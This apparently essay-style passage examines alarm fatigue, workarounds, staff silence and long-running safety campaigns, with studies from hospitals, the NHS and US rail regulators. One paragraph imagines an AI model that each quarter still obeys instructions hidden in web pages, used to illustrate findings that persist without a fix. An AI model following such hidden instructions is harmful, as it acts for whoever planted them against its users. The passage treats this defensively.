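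This works only if the nurse can tell the alarms apart. Someone who ignored nine in ten alarms at random would miss about nine in ten real events. People may still come to respond in roughly this way. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point to a tendency called probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so proves useful.

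Unlike habituation, this kind of discounting should fade if the alarm becomes more accurate, and it should not slow people's responses to alarms they trust. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether staff still hurry to the alarms that matter and whether responses to a useful alert decline over months.

### What the cameras showed

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, using up to six cameras in a patient's room. They recorded 40 sessions totaling 210 hours, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9 percent were actionable in intensive care but only 1.0 percent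 on the ward, where emergencies are rarer.

The researchers then looked at potentially serious alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared the nurse's response time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modeled response, intensive care | Modeled response, ward |
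|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Responses took two to three times as long after the heaviest exposure to alarms as after the lightest. In the raw figures for the ward, the median response after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after few alarms. The average was higher after 80 or more alarms because some responses were very late, with a quarter taking longer than 57 minutes. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was, and a nurse on a busy shift might have both more alarms and less time to respond.

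A larger study by the same group weakens the case for a short-term effect. Between July 2014 and November 2015, the researchers filmed 551 hours of care given by 38 nurses to 100 children. Recent exposure to non-actionable alarms made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, if they were looking after a single patient, or if no family member was at the bedside. Responses became a little slower with each hour of the shift.

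HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses responded to those 50 in under a minute on average, while the hospital reported a response time of about seven minutes for alarms in general. Bonafide took this as a sign that nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the slow responses harmed none of the 100 children.

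That fits discounting better than habituation. But the measure is somewhat circular, because whether a brief drop in oxygen counts as actionable may depend on whether a nurse arrives in time to treat it. The new nurses may have been faster because their experienced colleagues had habituated over the years, or because those colleagues had learned which alarms need no action. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours.

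Swedish emergency departments show a similar difference between urgent and routine alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe clinical ones in 132. With 100 more alarms an hour, the median rose by less than a second for the severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for the others. But a nurse interviewed compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, and others said that staff ignored alarms when several sounded at once.

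### Repeated reminders on a clinician's screen

Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other, using records of on-screen alerts instead of audible alarms. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine or a diabetes test, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

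Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30 percent lower for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These are comparisons between clinicians, so they do not prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. The researchers also used repetition only as a rough sign that a reminder was uninformative.

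Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their first month to look for habituation. Acceptance dropped after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because many of those patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and clinicians who already got more than 4,000 reminders a year may have been too unresponsive for acceptance to fall much further. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts for recruiting patients to a clinical trial, in which doctors' response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

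In one study, clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time also dismissed 88 percent of its repeats for the same patient. Those who first accepted it dismissed 52 percent of the repeats. Part of that gap must reflect differences between patients, but repeating a reminder rarely persuaded clinicians who had already rejected it, which may matter to anyone who has to keep reporting the same problem.

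### Cutting the number of alarms

Hospitals have reduced alarms in several ways, often by large amounts. At Johns Hopkins, where monitors averaged 350 alarms per patient per day, a committee of nurses, doctors and engineers rated each alarm by importance and made sure the critical ones had a backup. It then worked out a plan with each unit. *Johns Hopkins reports that it has reduced bedside alarms up to 74%* gives reductions of 24 to 74 percent across six units.

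Other hospitals have turned off alarms that nobody needs to act on. After its study, the San Francisco hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which had sounded 4,361 times in the month. The alarm was false 95 percent of the time, and guidelines recommend no treatment even when it is true. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021) reports that staff cut self-resolving alarms by 64 percent by widening the oxygen limits and adding delays.

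Staff can also tailor alarm limits to each patient. In one study in the 2026 review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, adjusting heart and breathing limits by 15 percent cut non-actionable alarms by 43 percent. Tailoring limits takes continuing effort, which may be why it often doesn't happen. According to *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (2017), staff changed the heart-rate limits for only half of patients, and usually too late to help much.

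These reductions can last. Philips (2026), which makes monitors and so has a commercial interest in the subject, summarizes a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which alarms fell by 75 percent in a pediatric intensive care unit and 82 percent in a cardiac unit. Two years later, alarms were still down by 74 percent. *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (Philips, 2026) describes another children's hospital, where notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years.

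It is much less clear that staff respond better when alarms are reduced. Harlem Hospital Center in New York tried to bring response times below 60 seconds by reducing alarms in its 20-bed adult intensive and coronary care units. Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017) reports that alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour within four months but response time did not improve. Afua Kunadu, who presented the results, said responses had become slower. In The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*, she suggests that reconditioning clinicians to treat alarms as something to act on may take years.

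The Harlem result fits poorly with the discounting explanation, which predicts faster responses once alarms are more accurate. But staff have to notice the improvement first. Removing false alarms does not give nurses more experience of real emergencies, and four months may be too short to revise a belief formed over a career. The observers also watched for only 20 minutes at a time, so they may not have seen many serious alarms.

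More recent results are mixed. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two units in an Israeli hospital that let nurses set alarm limits, which only doctors could do before. The share of monitor alarms that got any visible reaction, even a raised head, rose from 65 to 69 percent in the pediatric unit and stayed at 50 percent in the adult unit. Yet most nurses in both units said they felt more confident about setting limits. Training had somewhat better results in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), an Iranian study of 60 nurses in which effective responses rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent.

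Reducing the number of alarms does not reliably make staff feel better about them. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed 17 default settings in a 20-bed intensive care unit and retrained its nurses. The total number of alarms fell by 24 percent over ten weeks, and the number per patient-day fell by about a third. The 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the changes hardly changed their views. Most of the reduction came from switching off alarms for irregular heartbeats. The number of blood-pressure alarms, the most common type, stayed the same.

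*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes software used in a 56-bed unit that prompted nurses to reconsider an alarm's limit when they kept silencing it. The targeted alarms fell by only 4.7 percent, but nurses reported spending less time on needless alarms, and fewer reported having seen anyone ignore an important one. Being able to do something about a nuisance alarm may matter more to nurses than how often it sounds, but this is speculative because the study had no comparison unit and two of its researchers worked for the software's maker.

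Surveys are an uncertain guide to alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* and found no agreed definition. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician reported no fatigue from the hospital's computer alerts because the alerts were too poor to rely on. Someone who has stopped heeding a warning could give the same answers on a questionnaire as someone who was never bothered by it.

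The evidence on safety is reassuring but limited. Both studies that Philips summarizes found no increase in emergencies or transfers to intensive care, but such events are rare. The five San Francisco units had only 12 sustained ventricular tachycardia alarms in a month, from six patients, so a short before-and-after comparison on one unit could easily miss an increase in harm. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found that benefits varied, with little direct evidence on whether staff watched patients better afterwards or whether improvements lasted. Combining several measures was not clearly better than using one.

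### True findings that have no fix

The most dependable remedy in these studies is to remove alarms that are false or need no action. A chronic safety finding describes a real problem, so hiding it would repeat what Marshall's staff did when they marked the O-ring problem closed.

The closest medical parallel is permanent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors have stopped trying to end. An alarm for it can be correct every time and still give the nurse no new information. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors sound when the rhythm starts or stops and otherwise show a silent message. If the patient's heart rate stays just above the limit, they want the monitor to display a suggestion to raise the limit, then another to restore it when treatment has slowed the heart.

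Engineers also raised the limit for O-ring erosion to match what kept happening. Raising an alarm limit is easier to defend at the bedside, because doctors understand the rhythm and are treating the patient, and because the proposal includes a condition for restoring the limit. NASA had no such condition, and its engineers did not fully understand the damage. An organization that copies the idea of reporting only changes would need to be at least as sure as the doctors are that the unchanged state is tolerable.

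The way researchers classify hospital alarms also suits persistent safety findings poorly. They call an alarm actionable if it leads, or should lead, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Suppose a company tests its AI model every quarter and finds each time that the model still obeys instructions hidden in web pages. Even if nobody has a new repair to try, the company still has to limit what the model can access and check that those limits are in place. Yet without a new repair, the result would look non-actionable, and a hospital would consider silencing an alarm like that.

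Responding to an alarm also takes a nurse only seconds or minutes, whereas a chronic finding may need years of work from several teams. None of these studies followed people who kept receiving a correct and serious warning that they could not clear. The six new reminders in New York come closest, and acceptance of them mostly held up over the months, but a clinician could clear each one by ordering the vaccine or the test.

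## Hospital staff who stop reporting recurring problems

People who report problems can stop when no one responds, whereas a monitor keeps sounding. The organization then no longer receives reports of a fault that still exists.

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and counted 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. They chose all but the first hospital for its reputation for good nursing. Twenty-eight of the failures were errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy that a specialist then cancelled. The other 166 were what they called problems, which got in the way of the nurse's work, usually because supplies, equipment or information were missing or wrong.

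In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to carry on caring for the patient, a quick fix called a workaround. In the other 7 percent, about a dozen cases, the nurse also did something that might lead to the cause being removed, even if that was only telling somebody about the problem. Speaking up seems to have felt awkward. When an intensive care nurse left a specialized bed on the wrong unit, a colleague on that unit phoned the intensive care manager to explain how it had happened, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

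### How a good workaround hides a problem

One night an oncology nurse ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took enough for her colleagues as well. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but nobody responsible for linen learned that her unit had run out, and the other unit now had less. The hospital lost only a few minutes of a nurse's time, which no budget lists separately. Nurses elsewhere told the researchers that they sent for linen by taxi, which is more wasteful but produces a receipt that somebody in accounts may eventually question.

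Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures like these, which Tucker and Edmondson valued at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. The nurses made up much of that time by cutting breaks short and staying late without pay. Ninety-one percent of the problems came from a breakdown in getting materials or information to the nurse, so the cause usually lay outside the nurse's unit. A supply manager who wanted money for bigger deliveries would need evidence that the current ones were too small, and there was less of it when nurses coped well.

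Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle, and 70 percent of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to manage on their own. This is structural secrecy of the kind Vaughan found at NASA, except that here information is lost because capable staff handle problems themselves.

A workaround resembles a compensating control, except that nobody in charge has approved it or knows about it. If the nurse who always finds the spare linen goes on leave, the hospital loses that protection without having planned for it.

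Few of these problems were strictly chronic findings. Tucker and Edmondson stress that they were straightforward and fixable, like a regular meal tray delivered to a diabetic patient. Staff who don't report a problem that is easy to fix would probably be even less inclined to keep reporting one that can't be fixed, but the study did not test this. The sample was also small, with a third of the observation hours spent at one community hospital, and an observer who follows a nurse for one shift will miss a complaint made the next day.

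### Silence from futility and silence from fear

Some of the nurses had once tried to get the causes of recurring problems fixed. One recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

Management researchers study such decisions as "employee voice". *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022) reviewed 158 papers and defined voice as informal, optional communication to people higher up that aims to improve something. Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can spread through a whole organization when staff come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is not worth the effort.

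The danger of speaking up can be real. James Detert, who studies why employees keep quiet, notes in the Batten School's *Quiet quitting and great resignation have common cause* that employers can dismiss about three-quarters of US workers for nearly any reason. He also lists career damage and exclusion by colleagues among common fears. But people can stay quiet without any threat if they think reporting is futile, like the tenant who stopped reporting dead lights.

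Surveys that compare futility and fear as reasons for staying silent have mostly found futility more common. In a 2009 US survey, 26 percent of respondents had withheld a problem or an idea because raising it seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared the consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article by Ethan Burris, who also found futility 1.8 times as common as fear in one multinational company. An article by Detert, Burris and a colleague, reprinted by BusinessDay, puts the US sample at 439 full-time employees, so the difference is about 26 people. *The Bridge*, published by SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, cites newer research that also suggests this pattern, but says only that apathy "may be" more common than fear.

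The two reasons are hard to count separately because each strengthens the other. Suppose a nurse thinks that complaining about a broken hoist carries a small risk of annoying the ward manager. The nurse will probably take that risk if complaints lead to a repair half the time, but even a small risk is too much if the last ten complaints achieved nothing. If asked later why they kept quiet, the nurse could truthfully give either reason.

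The largest body of evidence comes from England's National Health Service. About 751,000 staff at NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and community care, answered its survey in late 2025 (NHS, 2026). The survey has separate questions on whether staff feel safe raising a concern and whether they expect it to lead to anything.

| Share of staff who agreed | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
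| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| I am confident my organization would address that concern | 59.5% | 55.5% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| I am confident my organization would address it | 49.8% | 47.6% |

More staff felt safe to speak up than expected a result. The difference was about one in eight respondents for concerns in general and nearly one in six for concerns about clinical safety. The National Guardian's Office, set up to support NHS staff who raise concerns, calls this an "action gap" in its *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) and says it is widening. But the gap was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021, because both kinds of confidence had fallen by about the same amount. The survey also measures attitudes rather than whether staff stay silent, and its figures count people who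 neither agreed nor disagreed as lacking confidence.

Staff may doubt that anyone acts on their reports partly because they never hear about the action taken. The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) points out that in the same survey, 86 percent of staff said their organization encourages them to report errors and near misses, and 67 percent said it acts to stop them happening again. But 39 percent did not agree that they get feedback on the changes made.

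Better feedback would not help much where managers have little progress to report. An earlier report, the National Guardian's Office's *Fear and Futility* (2023), mentions understaffing and worn-out buildings, which staff raise repeatedly and local managers often can't fix. Those managers may struggle to be heard themselves. These problems are chronic, at least from the ward's point of view, and a nurse who expects no extra colleagues this month is probably right. Like the nurses who discounted false alarms, people who have stopped reporting may have learned accurately from experience.

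Many staff who doubt that their organization will act evidently report problems anyway, however. NHS organizations appoint "guardians" to hear concerns confidentially. Staff brought them 20,362 cases in 2021/22 and 38,158 in 2024/25, while the share of staff who expected their organization to act barely changed. The increase is not necessarily good news, because there were more guardians by 2024/25 and some people go to a guardian after the usual route has failed.

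### A trial of managers who went to ask

If staff think nobody is listening, senior managers can visit them and ask what is wrong. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain adopted this practice, called management by walking around, after one US health system reported that it had improved staff attitudes to safety. Hospitals that adopt such a program voluntarily may already be well run, so Tucker and Singer (2013) chose hospitals at random in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*.

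They drew 24 hospitals from a random sample of 92 in the US to run the program for 18 months from January 2005. The other 68 served as controls. In each round, up to four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, separately spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in one area, for example the emergency department. They were also supposed to hold an open meeting with its staff about safety. The managers then met to discuss what they had learned, decided what to do about each problem, and were encouraged to tell staff what had changed. Each round took about three months, and then the managers moved to another area.

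The hospitals recorded 1,245 problems. On average, a work area identified 19 and acted on 11, so action often followed the managers' questions.

Before and after the program, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. Tucker and Singer had predicted that the visits would raise the ratings. Instead, ratings in the areas with the program fell by 0.17 points relative to the same kinds of area in control hospitals, after adjustment for differences such as hospital size and low starting scores. Given the margin of error, the relative drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third of a point. Without the adjustments, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69, which could easily be chance, while the controls stayed at 3.8. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. Earlier studies also give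 little reason to expect a large benefit. In one at a Veterans Affairs hospital, attitudes to safety worsened on two units with such a program but not on two without.

### Easy problems and important ones

Some areas did much better than others, and Tucker and Singer examined whether the problems managers chose to solve explained the difference. In 24 work areas at eight hospitals, staff had scored each problem for severity, frequency and ease of repair. An easy problem was one they could resolve within 30 days. One unit, for instance, bought carts for protective equipment so that staff would stop piling it on patients' tables. Tucker and Singer multiplied each problem's severity by its frequency to calculate its "value".

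Areas where easy problems made up a larger share of those solved had better ratings. An increase of 27 percentage points (one standard deviation) in that share was associated with a gain of about 0.27 points. (The figure in the article's text is a full point, but that does not match its regression table.) Solving more of the highest-value problems made no detectable difference.

The interviews suggest why. On one ward, the medicine room was so small that only one nurse at a time could prepare medicines, and managers worked out with staff how to move it to a larger space. A nurse there said that a safety issue might not get addressed "the way you want, but it still gets addressed." At another hospital, emergency staff complained of long waits for laboratory results. Their manager spent the whole open meeting having them rank the problems, and the department solved none of the ones it listed.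 Nurses' ratings there fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

The comparison does not show that units should pick easy problems over hard ones. The researchers did not assign anyone to either approach, and the comparison covered only 24 areas. These areas solved 88 percent of their highest-value problems on average, which left little variation to test. Areas that solved more of the important problems also tended to have a larger share of easy ones among their successes, so most had not chosen one approach over the other.

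The contrast between the best and worst areas is also partly an artifact of their starting ratings. The five areas that improved most had started with an average rating of 3.3, and the five that declined most had started at 4.1. One of the areas that declined had started at a perfect 5.0, so it could not have improved. Tucker and Singer reply that four of the 15 areas with the largest declines had started below the median, but the other 11 had not.

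Across 58 areas, ratings also improved more where senior managers took personal responsibility for a larger share of the problems. This fits with nurses' accounts of problems with causes in other departments, since a senior manager can spend money and give orders across departments. But managers may have been more likely to take responsibility for problems in areas where they already got on well with the staff.

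### Did unanswered questions do the harm?

Tucker and Singer suspect that the program raised expectations and then disappointed them. A safety officer at one hospital said that asking makes people more aware of problems, which become "a bone of contention" if nobody resolves them. The National Guardian's Office similarly warns that encouraging people to speak up and then failing to respond can breed disillusionment.

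The share of problems an area acted on was barely correlated with the change in its ratings (0.08). If that explanation were complete, areas that acted on more of their problems should have improved more. The records may not reflect what staff noticed. For example, one emergency department listed nine solutions that consisted of educating staff, which nurses might not have regarded as an answer. Still, the most direct test of the theory gave it little support.

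Alternatively, the visits may have taught nurses to notice faults they had been working around. They would then give lower ratings even if care was no worse, and a hospital might even welcome that. Tucker and Singer could not test this in the trial because hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents. When they later tried public data on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, they found no relationship. Some of the difference may also come from hospitals dropping out. Four of the 24 hospitals in the program did not finish it, and 20 of the 68 controls did not complete the second survey, though neither set of dropouts had differed from the remaining hospitals at the start.

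The Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* reports the researchers' advice to act on known problems and build the capacity to solve more, instead of collecting large numbers of reports. That is sensible even if the harm is uncertain, because collecting reports takes time that staff could spend fixing problems. The advice is less helpful for chronic findings, which are never easy to solve. An organization that always starts with the easy problems may satisfy its staff while leaving a hazard untouched, and the trial could not detect this because it measured only what staff thought.

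Managers can promise partial measures when they can't promise a solution. At one hospital, police were bringing dangerous patients to an emergency department that had two people on duty at night. The hospital could not stop the patients coming, but its plans included security cameras, panic buttons and a talk with the police. Ratings in that department still fell further than anywhere else, from 4.3 to 2.0, so partial measures do not guarantee that staff will feel heard.

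### Mindful organizing and chronic unease

The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term mindful organizing for the everyday habits by which a team notices and deals with the unexpected. They describe five habits: team members treat small failures as clues to larger ones, resist simple explanations, keep track of what is actually happening, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. Staff who work around a problem show some skill at recovery, but they neglect the first habit, because nobody asks whether the missing linen might be a sign of a larger problem in the supply system.

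Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe turned the idea into a nine-item questionnaire, the Safety Organizing Scale. Nurses rate the extent to which their unit does things like using handovers to discuss what to look out for, or talking about mistakes and how to learn from them. The researchers average the answers for each unit. In a 2007 study of 125 nursing units in 13 hospitals, units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. A second study that year found that the link with medication errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager.

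This evidence is correlational. Good staffing could make a unit both more mindful and less prone to error, and nurses on a unit with few errors may describe its habits more favorably. The counts also include only reported errors, so a unit whose nurses have given up reporting will look safe. If mindful units report a larger share of their mistakes, the link is probably stronger than it looks, but nobody can tell from the counts alone whether they do.

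Chronic unease is a similar idea about individual managers. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod describe it in *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (2014) as constant wariness about risk. They found that the term was commonly used but that little evidence supported a definition or a measure, so they sorted descriptions from nine articles into five themes. Fruhen and Flin list these in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers* (2016) as a tendency to worry, pessimism, vigilance, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", roughly the ability to picture how things could go wrong.

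The idea is attractive for a hazard that has caused no harm for years, because an uneasy manager does not treat a run of good outcomes as proof of safety. Pessimism will keep managers checking a seal they expect to fail, but it could also make them stop asking for money if they expect every request to be refused. Fruhen and Flin explored the five components in interviews with 27 senior managers. Interviews can show how these managers think and what they believe their unease achieves, but not whether their sites have fewer accidents.

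## Public lists of unsolved hazards: train control and the US High-Risk List

Some public bodies have the job of repeating warnings about problems that remain unsolved. Two in the United States began publishing lists of such problems in 1990. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Until 2023 it also kept a Most Wanted List of the improvements it considered most urgent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, keeps a High-Risk List of programs prone to waste, fraud or failure. Neither body can make anyone follow its recommendations. "We have no power of our own to act," the NTSB's chairman said in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal.

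The longest railroad campaign on the Most Wanted List was for automatic braking, now called positive train control (PTC). Train drivers sometimes fall asleep, misread a signal or look at a phone. Equipment on a PTC locomotive receives speed limits and signals by radio and slows or stops the train if the driver does not follow them. It is meant to prevent collisions and speed-related derailments, and to keep trains out of work zones and away from switches left in the wrong position.

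PTC only loosely fits the definition of a chronic finding. In 1970 no existing system could work across the whole network, but by the 1990s the dispute was mostly about whether a fix was worth the cost.

### Why automatic braking took 50 years

In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). In its first recommendation, in 1970, the Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates the industry, only to "study the feasibility" of requiring automatic control where passenger trains have to meet other trains.

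Automatic train control was already an old idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* describes a federal order of 1922 that made 49 railroads fit automatic devices on some of their lines. A second order, in 1947, required either such devices or in-cab signals for trains running at 80 miles an hour or more. In 1983 the FRA considered changing the speed threshold and found no compelling reason to.

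Technology was an obstacle at first. Railroads began developing radio-based systems in 1983, but these worked only on lines with signals throughout, and about 40 percent of the North American network has no signals. The railroads also judged the systems too expensive to install nationwide. After another collision in 1986, the Board asked for federal standards, and in 1990 it put train control on its first Most Wanted List.

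From then on, cost was the main obstacle. In 1994 the FRA valued the safety benefits of automatic control at $34.5 million a year. The NTSB replied that one serious passenger accident could cost more than that in lawsuits, and that automatic control would never pay for itself through safety benefits alone. In another letter, the NTSB noted that the FRA had undertaken to identify the most dangerous routes within four years and require the equipment wherever a cost-benefit analysis supported it, so the FRA evidently believed it had the authority to act.

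A commuter train and an Amtrak train collided near Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, killing 11 people. The Board then asked the FRA to require automatic control on all lines with commuter and intercity passenger trains. The FRA answered in 1998 that the equipment was expensive and that passenger railroads might cut services to pay for it, which would push travelers to less safe transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits.

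The FRA had a reasonable case. It estimated that PTC could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in rail-related accidents, but about 95 percent of them were trespassing on the tracks or died at road crossings, and PTC does not help in either case. In 2009 the FRA estimated that PTC would cost $9.5 to $13.1 billion over 20 years, about 20 times its safety benefits of $440 to $674 million.

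The Board's own figures are similar. The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents that PTC would have prevented, from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. By 2019 these accidents had killed nearly 300 people, or roughly six a year, and, according to Metro Magazine, injured about 6,700. The two agencies therefore seem to have agreed fairly closely on the number of deaths but disagreed on how much to spend to prevent them.

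### Chatsworth, the law and the missed deadline

In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. Chlorine escaping from a tank car killed nine people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes. The accident was one reason members of Congress introduced bills in 2007 that would have required positive train control (PTC) in some circumstances.

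On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, missed a red signal, probably while texting, and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 19 days later, and the president signed it on October 16. The act gave railroads until December 31, 2015, to install positive train control (PTC) on lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carried the most toxic chemicals.

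On the day the law was signed, NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker urged everyone to start work so that the Board could begin removing items from its list "in the not-too-distant future." The NTSB (2008) removed PTC 12 days later, when railroads still had about 18 months to submit their plans and longer to install the systems. In the *Lautenberg Statement on NTSB Decision to Remove PTC* (Office of Senator Lautenberg, 2008), the law's sponsor welcomed the removal as recognition of the law but added that the industry and its regulators had "much work to do."

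The Board had treated a legal promise of a fix as if the fix had already been made. NASA did something similar in 1988, when it closed the issue of damage to *Atlantis* because it was changing the nose-cap material. But the Board removed PTC only from the Most Wanted List and kept individual recommendations to railroads open.

After the law required railroads to install PTC, technology again became the main obstacle. Railroads run trains on one another's tracks, so a locomotive's equipment has to work with several companies' systems. Radio spectrum was scarce in cities, and the many subsystems took a long time to test. At a forum in February 2013, an FRA official named only four railroads that might be on schedule.

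The Board had restored PTC to its list a few months earlier, after a four-year absence. Bowen reports in *NTSB adds PTC to its Most Wanted list* that the railroads' trade association responded that 2012 was on course to be their safest year on record and that the 2015 deadline was unrealistic.

Another problem was that only Congress could move the deadline. In 2012 the Senate approved a provision that would have let the Department of Transportation grant extensions one year at a time, but the final law left it out. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) argued that additional authority could help.

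As the deadline approached, freight railroads told Congress that they would have to stop carrying chlorine and similar chemicals, according to the House Transportation Committee (2018). Some would have had to suspend all freight on the affected lines. Because towns use chlorine to purify drinking water, enforcing the deadline would have hurt many people besides the railroads. In October 2015 Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the hardware by then. A deadline for a whole industry is harder to enforce than an exception that expires for one aircraft at a time.

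People continued to die in accidents that PTC was designed to prevent. A speeding commuter train derailed in the Bronx in December 2013, killing four, and an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight. Fatal accidents followed in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, on lines where railroads were still installing the system. The railroads finished installing it by the final deadline of December 31, 2020. The FRA estimated the full cost at about $14 billion.

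### What the Most Wanted List achieved

Supporters of such lists can argue that because the Board kept repeating its recommendation, Congress had a response ready when the Chatsworth accident happened. Congress was already considering a PTC requirement a year earlier, and the Congressional Research Service writes that the accident "expedited" the process. The Board's arguments had reached the people drafting the law. In 2002 a Senate committee agreed with the Board that progress was too slow, which led to the FRA's 2004 study. One of the Board's directors testified at House hearings in 2005 and 2006, and a Senate committee's report on the bill cited the Board's estimate of preventable accidents.

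PTC spent 18 years on the list before Congress required it. The 11 deaths near Silver Spring led to no such law, although the NTSB had been recommending PTC for years. *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016) quotes an FRA analysis that slow deployment was "generally deemed acceptable" before Graniteville and Chatsworth because of the cost. According to the FRA, even the NTSB generally accepted the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's letters.

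Both views are probably right. The deaths explain why Congress acted when it did, and the Board's campaign helps explain what Congress required. But the campaign also included accident reports, letters and testimony, which the Board would probably have produced without a list, so it is impossible to say how much the list itself contributed.

People can also fail to scrutinize a solution that is already available. In a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Ellig and Horney found that the hearings and committee reports did not compare PTC with any other way of reducing human error. Only one witness mentioned the FRA's finding that PTC's costs exceeded its safety benefits. This may be one reason Congress set a deadline that most railroads could not meet.

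Some cheaper protection already existed. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither of the railroads in the Chatsworth and Bronx accidents had fully deployed older signaling devices that could have reduced the risk. The Bronx line had a system that kept trains apart but did not enforce the speed limit on the curve. After the derailment, the FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control and, until it did, to put a second crew member on trains at certain places. That was a compensating control the railroad could have adopted years earlier. The long campaign for a complete solution may have distracted from partial ones, though there is no direct evidence of this.

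The Board's independence did prevent railroads and regulators from closing its recommendations, whereas Marshall's staff at NASA marked the O-ring entry closed after the contractor asked them to. After the Silver Spring collision, the Board recommended that CSX, which owned the track, install PTC. It marked that recommendation "closed – acceptable action" only in January 2021, after the railroads had met the deadline. An independent body can keep a finding open for decades because it does not have to pay for the repair, but for the same reason it may recommend repairs that cost more than they are worth.

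### Why the Most Wanted List ended

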